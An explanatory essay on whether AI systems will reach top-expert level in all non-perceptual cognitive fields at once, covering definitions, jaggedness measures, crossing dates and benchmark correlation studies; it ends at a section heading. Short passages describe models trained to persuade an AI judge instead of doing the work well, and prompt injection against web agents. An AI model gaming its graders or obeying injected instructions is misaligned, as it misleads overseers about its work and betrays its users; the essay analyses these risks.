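# Whether AI will match top human experts in all non-perceptual cognitive work at about the same time

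## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large language models now do much of the work people do at a computer. They write software, answer scientific questions and draft documents, sometimes better than most professionals and sometimes worse than a careful beginner. Forecasters disagree about how long this unevenness will last. Some expect AI systems to match the best human experts at nearly everything done on a computer within a short period, with vision and physical work as the exceptions. Others expect ability to stay uneven, with years between the first fields in which AI overtakes experts and the last.

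Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) hypothesise in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that very uneven AI systems will tend to complement workers, who keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. More even systems might change employment little until they become cheaper than workers, and then replace them quickly and wholesale.

The single-event view holds that AI systems will match top human experts, at competitive quality, speed and cost, in all cognitive work whose difficulty does not lie mainly in seeing or hearing, and that this will happen in every field at roughly the same time. The view combines several definitions and forecasts, so no single author should be held to all of it.

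Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has come closest to stating the claim precisely. He defines top-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI) as AI that is strictly better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at least twice as fast, and within a factor of five on cost. This threshold doesn't specify how much time passes between AI surpassing experts in the first field and in the last. The same is true of a trajectory in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and has significant advantages in certain domains.

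### Which tasks count

A cognitive task is one that a person could do remotely, at a computer, but the boundary is not always clear. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives the example of her husband, a chemist, who could in theory have shown a senior colleague around his laboratory on a video call and asked for advice. The colleague would be working remotely, but his advice would draw on forty or fifty years of handling equipment. Toner also doubts that chatting with one person by text, which AI already does well, has much in common with managing a video meeting of people who want different things. The definition includes both tasks, so the claim has to cover both.

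A perceptual task is one whose difficulty lies mainly in seeing or hearing, such as reading a medical scan, following a video or judging where things are in an image. Many remote jobs, such as video editing, combine perceptual and non-perceptual tasks. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt guessed that AI would take over video editing at around the time AI research becomes fully automatic, and added that the date depends heavily on how much effort developers put into understanding video. The OECD's AI capability indicators cover nine domains. Excluding vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence leaves six, which make a reasonable first list of what the claim covers: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory.

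Anyone testing the claim has to decide beforehand which fields count as perceptual. Otherwise, a defender could reclassify any field where AI lags as perceptual, and no result could count against the claim.

TEDAI, the closest definition to this claim, does not exempt perception. Greenblatt, who defined it, has since said that fully automating AI research and development (AI R&D), meaning that AI systems produce better AI systems without needing human researchers, probably takes less ability than TEDAI does. TEDAI may demand more because it requires AI to overcome every weakness relative to people, including poor vision. Greenblatt therefore expects some delay between the two, though probably a short one.

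### Who the experts are, and what it takes to match them

Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) require less than the claim does. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". An AI system could meet both standards and still be worse than the best tax lawyers or immunologists.

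"Top expert" also needs a numerical threshold. Morris and colleagues use the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The human entrants averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the top 3 per cent. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25, or 2.29 standard deviations above the mean, just short of the 99th percentile on a normal curve. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, but a perfect score of 15 points is only 2.5 standard deviations above it. If top experts are defined as the top one in a thousand, no model could reach that threshold on this test.

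Greenblatt also limits the experts to AI systems that were available by January 2023. If an expert could hand the work to a newer model, the test would be comparing AI with itself.

He also changed his terms for speed and cost. He originally required AI to cost half as much as people, but dropped this because even very capable systems might never meet it. Once AI dominates a field, wages there should fall and computing prices rise until employers hardly care which they use. Under the looser factor of five, an AI system could qualify as TEDAI even if people remained cheaper for some tasks.

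Other versions of the threshold are weaker. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, sets the threshold at AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". This short definition has no condition on speed or price. Greenblatt worries that the group has made its threshold a little weaker in practice than it intended. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he therefore specifies that the AI should be preferable to the top human expert in any reasonably important field of R&D, as long as the work is purely remote. He has also relaxed his requirement by excluding narrow, job-specific experience, such as an engineer's knowledge of one particular operation deep in the computer chip supply chain, which no outsider has, human or machine. Otherwise, jobs of this kind would delay the date when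 AI matches experts in the last field, for reasons that have little to do with ability.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes three thresholds for AI in a whole sector of the economy. AI is adequate when it could make some progress in the sector with no people at all. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Cotra estimates that, for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Dates for different fields are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold. Comparing parity in programming with supremacy in law would show a gap of years caused by the difference in definitions.

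Testing the claim also requires choosing whether AI must match experts on a test or in their jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. AI may match experts on a benchmark well before an employer would notice.

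### Jaggedness

Unevenness in AI ability across tasks that people find similarly hard is usually called jaggedness. Toner traces the term to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that these models do some things extremely well and fail catastrophically at others, and that it is not always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with people, in whom knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood".

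Nobody is equally good at everything, and Morris and colleagues point out that even averages over many people have peaks and valleys. They therefore measure a model's jaggedness by how far its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human one, so a model with the same peaks and valleys as people counts as smooth. For each task, they subtract the human mean from the model's score, divide by the human standard deviation, and cap the result at some limit, such as three in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped scores across all tasks.

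The paper illustrates the index with two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on AIME, a mathematics contest, and −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. The newer model did better on both tasks, and its scores were closer together. Two tasks are far too few to show a trend, and the paper gives these numbers only to demonstrate the method. The human comparison groups also differ. The mathematics scores come from contest entrants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle scores represent people in general.

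Even a well-measured index of unevenness would not settle the claim, because it describes ability levels at one moment, while the claim is about when AI matches experts in each field. The index would also count unevenness that is irrelevant to the claim. For example, a system slightly better than the best lawyers and vastly better than the best programmers would be uneven, even though it had matched the experts in both fields.

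### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Karpathy's remark about people runs together two ideas, that abilities are correlated and that they improve together. Arguments about AI often add another and treat all of them as one:

- Models that are good at one thing are good at other things.
- All abilities improve at similar rates.
- All abilities reach expert level at similar dates.

The claim is that AI will reach the level of top human experts at about the same date in all non-perceptual cognitive work. A strong correlation between abilities does not establish this, because it comes from comparing models with one another. If the models that rank high in mathematics also rank high in law, the correlation is strong, even if every one of those models is beyond the experts in mathematics and well short of them in law. Similar rates of improvement do not establish the claim either, because AI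 would still reach expert level later in the fields where it started further behind.

The claim also doesn't require AI to improve at similar rates in different fields. For example, if AI's ability in one field is at 100 and rises 20 points a year, it will reach an expert level of 140 in two years. If its ability in another field is at 150 and rises only 5 points a year, a quarter of that rate, it will also take two years to reach an expert level of 160.

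### Crossing dates

A crossing date is the date on which the best AI system first matches a stated level of human performance in a given domain. Suppose that ability in domain *i* stands at $a_i$ today and rises by $b_i$ a year, so that after *t* years it is $a_i + b_i t$, and let $h_i$ be the level of the experts on the same scale. Then the crossing date, in years from now, is

$$T_i = \frac{h_i - a_i}{b_i}$$

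The spread of crossing dates is the time between the earliest and the latest $T_i$ over a stated set of domains. According to the claim, this spread will be small.

Correlation between AI's abilities in different domains does little to make them reach expert level at the same time, as an invented example shows. AI ability is 150 in each of three domains and rises by 15 points a year in each, but the experts' level differs between domains.

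| Domain | Expert level | Crossing date at 15 points a year | Crossing date at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0 years | 0 years |
| B | 160 | 0.67 years | 0.33 years |
| C | 180 | 2 years | 1 year |

The three abilities improve in lockstep, so the AI's scores on them have a correlation of one, but the dates when they reach the level of top human experts are still spread over two years. Doubling the rate of progress halves that spread to one year without making the AI's profile of abilities any more even.

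The claim could therefore come true in two different ways. AI's ability relative to experts could become similar across domains, or progress could become so fast that AI covers even large differences in distance in little time. At ten times the original rate, the spread in the example shrinks to about ten weeks. But the speed-up has to reach the lagging domains early. If only A and B accelerate, domain C still crosses after two years and the spread does not change. If progress in every domain doubles in speed after the first year, C has reached 165 by then and covers the remaining 15 points in six months, so the spread is a year and a half.

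Straight lines are a simplification, and real progress may not follow them, but the test still needs $h_i$. Scores of AI models, however many, yield estimates of only $a_i$ and $b_i$, so the expert level has to come from top experts who take the same tests. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) has a chart that comes close to showing crossing dates. It plots AI results on selected benchmarks from 2012 to 2025 against human performance, set at 100 per cent. Several lines cross the human mark, but the line for agents operating a computer was still below it in 2025. Human performance on a benchmark is not necessarily that of top experts, so these crossings may come earlier than the ones the claim is about.

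The choice of domains matters as much as the data. A milestone that covers all tasks is reached only when AI can do the last of them. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, calculates that if AI provides little help with activities that make up 1 per cent of research work, the whole can go at most 100 times faster, however fast the other 99 per cent becomes. Similarly, dividing cognitive work into more domains makes it more likely that AI will match experts in one of them very late, and AI may match experts in "virtually all" tasks years before it does so in "all" of them. The date of the first match depends just as much on which domains are counted. Chess programs overtook the best human players decades ago, so counting chess as a domain already refutes the claim. A fair test would use broad fields of paid work,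 or measure the time between AI matching experts in half the fields and matching them in, say, 95 per cent.

"Roughly the same time" also needs a numerical definition. Almost anyone would accept a spread of one year and nobody would accept ten, but where to set the limit between them depends on how the claim will be used. A ministry planning for unemployment could treat milestones two years apart as simultaneous. Someone modelling the automation of AI R&D could not, because milestones there may follow each other within months.

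Public forecasts are divided. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, reported in April that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI within a couple of years. Brockman said it is "still going to be jagged" but will have a floor of ability high enough for almost any intellectual task done at a computer. This is close to the single-event view, with unevenness remaining above the floor, but being able to do these tasks is a weaker standard than doing them as well as the best experts. Toner thinks the unevenness may well last, and that this is compatible with AI eventually becoming better than people at most or all things. Morris and colleagues also believe jaggedness is likely to endure, but allow that it could be temporary.

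## Reasons to expect abilities to rise together or apart

Whether AI matches experts in different fields at about the same time depends largely on how it acquires its abilities. Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. People who expect abilities to rise together think gains from these stages carry over to many other tasks, while those who expect abilities to rise at different rates think a model mostly gets good at what it has practised.

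### One model trained on everything

The leading developers train a single model for all kinds of work, so a better way of training it should improve all its abilities. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued along these lines in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei has believed since 2017 that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors, such as computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, and the length of training.

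Broad training is important for general skill. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and its skill carried over poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, which amounts to a rough linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course. Developers first trained models on mathematics contests, then on code, and now on many other tasks, and he thinks sufficiently varied training will produce general skill.

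Patel asked why companies pay to teach models individual tools, such as the messaging program Slack, if models will soon learn new tools on the fly. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said the company wants enough variety in training for skill to carry over and isn't trying to cover every skill. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that RL produces broad skill. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, which are practice settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. On Reed's reading of Mechanize's account, one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. He thinks that if RL did produce broad skill, AI companies would have demonstrated it much more clearly by now.

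The spending is weak evidence, because a developer would buy many environments whether each taught a separate skill or all of them together taught a general skill. Experiments that train a model in one field and test it in another are better evidence.

Even if Amodei is right about transfer, AI would still match the experts later in the fields where it started further behind.

### Paying for every domain

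Abilities could also rise together because developers deliberately train models on all of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why new models tend to improve on many tests at once. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so improves performance on all the tasks. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and raising one does nothing for the others. Models still improve at many tasks because customers want many abilities and developers pay to improve each one.

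AI abilities have sometimes risen separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch finds a little evidence for the contingent one in Anthropic's models, which are strong at agentic coding but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence. A clearer test would be whether generally strong models do well on an unusual task that no model has trained on. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

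Whether abilities rise together or apart matters most if investment slows. Suppose that at today's pace AI would match the best programmers in one year and the best lawyers in three, and that halving investment would halve the pace.

| | Programming | Law | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full investment | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
| Deep world, half the investment | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
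| Contingent world, only law's budget halved | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years |

In a deep world, a slowdown affects all abilities together. In a contingent world, developers can prioritize the abilities that earn the most and let others fall behind, and an ability that nobody pays for stops improving. Epoch therefore expects broad progress in a contingent world to last only as long as growth and investment let developers keep paying for it.

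Epoch doubts that there is any limit in principle to training on everything, but in practice the data may not exist for most kinds of work. Programmers leave behind the code itself, whereas people in most other occupations leave descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed thinks AI is in the same position with most work today as it would be with coding if the internet had never existed. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write compellingly about the game but isn't much good at playing it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good, whether or not the advice wins games.

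A 2026 forum essay, *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, considers where AI would improve if its progress in each field depended on data from that field. It would do well in programming, mathematics and digital games because developers can simulate them or score them automatically. Business operations might follow once companies use AI agents widely enough to produce records of the work. Progress in medicine would need many expensive experiments. The essay gives only about a 20 per cent chance that this dependence will make AI progress seriously slower than the AI Futures Project's median forecasts.

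### Tasks that are hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can test code or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution as many times as training requires. In her October 2025 talk, Toner contrasted such tasks with planning a child's summer. A parent has to combine sleepaway camps, week-long camps and day camps, read reviews, check accreditation and find out where the child's friends are going. This doesn't take great intellect, but it would be difficult to write a program to score the plan.

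The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, expects a "jagged edge of intelligence" for this reason. Karpathy, in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, says that to practise, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for success. Programming meets all three conditions, but summer planning barely meets them, since a family has one summer a year and learns months later whether the plan was good.

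Amodei replies that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't, though he gave Patel no measurements. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent, and said his one fundamental doubt concerned work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects it to be because AI mastered everything checkable and much of the rest, but not all of it. AI would then match top experts at widely different times in different kinds of work, despite a good deal of transfer.

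More tasks may also become checkable. Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that documents will come with a checklist showing that several language models have found them accurate, consistent, original and readable. Mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with formal tools such as Lean, and programmers check AI-written code with tests. Cunningham expects all other knowledge work to follow as models get better at verifying it. But Lean applies fixed rules, while a language model that judges originality can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the document. If developers use such a judge for RL, they will be training models to persuade it.

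Poor feedback also limits people. A strategist who finds out only every few years whether a decision was right can't practise much. Even the best experts in such fields may not be very good, so AI would have to improve less to match them.

### Context, adversaries and relationships

Some work depends on context that is hard to write into a prompt. Toner described a colleague at her Georgetown University research centre who spends essentially all her time managing its finances. She uses several awkward university portals and consults guidance that is partly out of date. She also has to know who can approve an exception, and whether to email, phone or message them. A programmer's code, by contrast, is already text that a model can read. Toner suspects that an AI system built to handle Georgetown's finances would have to be rebuilt for the next institution.

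An AI system has advantages in learning a new job. Patel points out that it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they know. He thinks these advantages should make AI easier to bring into a company than a new employee, so he suspects companies keep hiring people because the models still lack some ability.

The best financial administrator in the world wouldn't know Georgetown's portals on the first day either. Greenblatt's revised threshold excludes narrow, job-specific experience for much the same reason. It is fairer to compare how quickly AI and a capable newcomer would learn the job, and a newcomer can learn a lot by asking colleagues.

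In other work, AI has to cope with people who try to make it fail. Toner says that nobody is trying to mislead the AI that scientists use in their own research, whereas a military user's enemy has every reason to do so. AI agents on the open web are exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Toner accepts that models are becoming harder to trick, but expects large differences between industries to remain.

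However, opponents can also provide practice. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* describes how AlphaGo improved by repeatedly playing games and adding them to the examples it trained on. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and no human games. Developers can similarly train models against simulated attackers, but real attackers don't have to follow the simulation's rules. They can also try thousands of times against identical copies of a model, and a trick that works on one copy is likely to work on all of them. AI might therefore match experts in ordinary conditions well before it matches them under attack, and its crossing date in such a field would depend on which conditions the test used.

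Relationships and hands-on experience also matter in jobs that people can mostly do at a computer. Toner's example is an event planner, who can do much of the work online but benefits from walking through a venue and knowing particular suppliers. One reader of her talk had helped teach an electronics lab course over Zoom during the pandemic and called it "damn near impossible".

That reader's experience also shows that people lose something when they work remotely, and the claim compares AI with people working remotely. A planner at a computer can't walk through the venue either, but still has memories of earlier venues and the trust of suppliers. Written accounts might give a model some of that experience. Trust takes time to build, and faster computers can't do much to shorten that time.

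### Stored skill and new learning

Greenblatt thinks current models are not yet very "smart" and compensate with broad knowledge and well-practised methods, most of them specific to a field. Psychologists call accumulated knowledge and skill crystallised intelligence, and the ability to work out something new fluid intelligence. The two are closely correlated in people because their time and memory are limited. A model can train for longer and retain far more, so a high exam score is weaker evidence of the ability to handle unfamiliar problems in a model than in a person. Greenblatt adds that models are better at adapting to something new within a short task than at learning efficiently over a long period.

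If he is right, AI will match experts earlier in work where practice is enough than in work that demands months of learning. He expects AI to fully automate AI R&D while it is still worse than people at learning new things. He expects it to overtake people at everything within a few months to a few years of that point. He also thinks that by the time AI learns as well as people do, it will be far beyond them in most fields.

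Some of Greenblatt's critics blame the training data instead. A model predicts the next word trillions of times and then works through perhaps ten million short puzzles, questions and bug fixes. People then ask it to do days of original research, though it has never practised anything so long. Greenblatt replied that people who had only ever done varied, difficult eight-hour school projects would probably struggle with a year-long project at first and then succeed. One critic, who had taught philosophy to undergraduates, disagreed, saying that students who had written only three-paragraph essays found long papers hard, and that people who do research well have usually completed several projects of similar length. Greenblatt answered that a person can also learn from a task while doing it, whereas a model would need far too many examples. Another participant thought evolution had already given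 people a basic grasp of long-term goals, which models have to learn from text that contains little of it.

Some of the trouble AI models have with long tasks may come from unreliability. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the task, it completes 77 per cent of five-step tasks but only 8 per cent of fifty-step tasks. At 99 per cent per step, the figures are 95 and 61 per cent. Training that makes a model slightly more reliable at each step could therefore greatly improve its performance on long tasks without making it any better at learning.

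The evidence is mixed on whether AI abilities rise together. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* observes that models have become much better at chess since 2023, although the number of chess games in their basic training data probably changed little. That suggests some general improvement. A commenter on the essay countered with ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that people can mostly solve at a glance. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, produced about half a first Harry Potter book's worth of reasoning on each puzzle, which the commenter took as a sign of brute force.

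If models lag in some fields mainly because they lack practice material, developers will have to collect it field by field, and when models match experts in each field will depend on which fields developers choose. If the main cause is instead that models lack the ability to learn, one better method could improve them in many lagging fields together.

### Whether automated research would close the gaps

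Many people who expect unevenness in AI abilities to disappear argue that automated AI researchers can find and fix whatever weaknesses remain. Greenblatt bases about a quarter of his expectation of human-level learning on a version of this argument, that large numbers of automated researchers would find a way to achieve it. He bases half on projecting progress towards automating today's AI research, and the last quarter on projecting progress in learning itself.

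One critic found this close to circular, since AI that is poor at working out new things would have to invent a way to become good at it. Greenblatt replied that AI can probably do the necessary research without being very good at learning new things. Much AI research consists of listing plausible ideas and trying them, which suits current models. Even so, today's methods might still fall short of human ability in some fields after automated researchers had pushed them to their limit.

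Reed asks how the automated researchers would know that a repair had worked. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Programming is among the easiest kinds of work to check, and Reed is far less hopeful about testing whether a model could become president of the United States. Researchers in an isolated data centre would see scores rise on their own tests without knowing whether the models were improving at the work itself.

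Reed considers several ways around the problem. Models might learn from fewer examples, but that doesn't help when there are none, and he suspects that no AI company has data on which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. Researchers might simulate the missing experience, but in markets the outcome depends on preferences that people reveal only when they choose, so the information doesn't exist until someone offers the product. He compares this with the twelve-hour board game Twilight Imperium, in which the other players make his weeks of planning useless within minutes.

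AI could also be superhuman at learning on the job by the time it is deployed. Reed doubts that researchers could tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a varied set of real problems.

Reed's objection is strongest where success depends on what other people decide, as in business, politics and war. It is weaker where the work consists largely of text or follows known principles. He makes an exception for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work, because an AI company can learn by doing this work for itself. Advanced AI might also write much better simulations than people can, or make better use of existing data in chemistry and materials science. One commenter on Reed's essay wrote that the ability to generalise can appear suddenly after long training, and that companies could collect feedback first from industries where AI is easy to introduce.

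Reed doesn't think any field is permanently closed to AI. He expects the missing data to come from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies building and running businesses themselves. If he is right, the last crossing dates will depend on how fast either happens. Meanwhile, automated research would help most in fields with good tests, where AI is often already furthest ahead, so the spread of crossing dates might widen before it narrowed.

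### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the problem of checking into an economic model. They give each task *i* a cost to automate, $c_A$, and a cost for a person to verify the result, $c_H$:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}, \qquad c_H(i) = w\,\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_i$ is how complicated the task is to measure, $K_C$ is computing power, and $A$ and $K_{IP}$ are public and proprietary knowledge. In the cost of checking, $w$ is the expert's wage, $S_{nm}$ is the expert's experience, and $t_{fb}$ is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was good. That delay is milliseconds for an error in code and years for a venture capital investment. Experience helps an expert judge sooner, but experienced people also cost more.

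Automation is worthwhile when $c_A$ is below the human wage, and checking is affordable when $c_H$ is below a budget $B$. Work falls into four kinds depending on which of these conditions hold, and automation is safe and productive only when both hold.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

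Firms may still automate work in the Runaway Risk Zone because the AI is cheap and the firm doesn't bear the full cost of undetected errors. So adoption alone would be poor evidence that AI had matched the experts.

The model also shows how one source of progress can lower every cost and still leave a wide spread. Suppose that computing power multiplied by knowledge doubles every *d* years and that wages stay constant. The time between two tasks becoming cheap enough to automate is then

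$$T_j - T_i = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{H}_j}{\mathcal{H}_i}\right)$$

If one task is 16 times as complicated to measure as another, the gap is four doublings, which is four years if each doubling takes a year and one year if each takes three months. Faster progress shortens the gap, as it did for crossing dates in the earlier three-domain example. Nobody has measured $\mathcal{H}$ for real occupations, so the model can't predict how long the gap will be.

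Computing power does not appear in the formula for $c_H$, so adding more makes the work cheaper but not the human checking. Catalini and colleagues also consider firms that use AI as the checker, for which the cost of checking falls towards zero as computing power grows. They warn that the AI doing the work and the AI checking it may miss the same errors, in which case a firm would see fewer reported errors whether or not the work had improved.

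## Correlations between benchmark scores

Researchers have tried to measure how closely AI abilities have moved together so far by analyzing benchmark scores with methods that psychologists developed to study human intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence contributed to all the scores. Recent studies have found the same correlation among AI models' benchmark scores, and it is usually stronger than in people.

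### Reducing a table of scores to a few dimensions

The studies start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researchers calculate a correlation for every pair of columns. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and about 0 when a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on the other. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. If two benchmarks rank five models identically, except that the first and third models are swapped, the rank correlation is 0.6.

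Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses the whole table. The analyst usually standardises each column, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark counts equally. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. This sum is the first principal component, and each further component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. If the first component has only positive weights and captures much of the variation, the data have a general factor, a single dimension reflecting that models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others.

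How much the first component captures depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, its share of the variance is

$$s = r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

If tests correlate at 0.5, five of them give a share of 60 per cent and forty give 51 per cent. Even five uncorrelated tests give 20 per cent. A share of 90 per cent from a handful of tests and a share of 50 per cent from several dozen therefore differ less than they appear to.

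Factor analysis is similar to PCA, but it treats each score as the result of a few shared abilities plus an error specific to that test, caused, for example, by a confusing instruction. PCA doesn't separate out these errors, so some of them end up in its components.

A general factor summarizes differences between models, and it could arise in several ways. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical pattern from the theory that one mental capacity causes it. Psychologists have argued over that theory for a century. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, thought that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same ones. In AI models, the cause could be a shared way of processing information, developers training on much the same text, or later models being better at everything.

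A general factor also doesn't imply high ability. Scores from a hundred very weak models could show a strong general factor, as long as the least weak models scored highest on every test.

### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large set of language tests. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension (33 per cent of the variance), predicting the next word (31 per cent) and reasoning (17 per cent). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

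With so few models, the statistical fit was poor. It reached 0.70 on one standard measure, where social scientists usually want at least 0.90. But models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which suggests that these are separate abilities.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They chose twelve tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. A statistical model with those four abilities under one general factor didn't give a sensible solution. The model that fit had a general factor, which accounted for 66 per cent of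 the variance, and a much weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined.

The average correlation between the twelve tests was 0.73. In people it is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac think the correlation is higher for AI partly because the scores are less noisy, since models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, which is above the human figure. The tests were also similar to each other. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and none tested spatial ability. The three measures of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" because they thought a claim of general intelligence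 would need a wider range of tests.

### One dominant factor in newer models

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or everything else) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The notes on method give these two medians the other way round, but only this order fits Epoch's conclusion that correlations across categories are nearly as high as within them.) A model's rank in mathematics thus predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

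Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and each benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. The researchers were dissatisfied with the benchmarks because many of them seem to measure the same thing. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their results on standard benchmarks. But one version of a test, in which the model is shown a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard results. Ten models is a very small sample, but the example shows that a general factor covers only the kinds of test that go into it.

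Epoch AI also ran a PCA on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

The next component was barely larger than those Epoch found in random data of the same shape. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal, such as doing simulated office work or operating a computer. It had negative weights on video, physical reasoning about images, and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch nicknamed it "Claudiness".

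This leftover variation grouped vision with very hard mathematics and put tests of computer use, where a model has to read a screen, at the opposite end. If perception were the only ability that didn't track the others, the variation should have separated vision from everything else. This is only mild evidence against treating perception as the sole exception, because the component is so weak and may mostly reflect what one company chose to work on.

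### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

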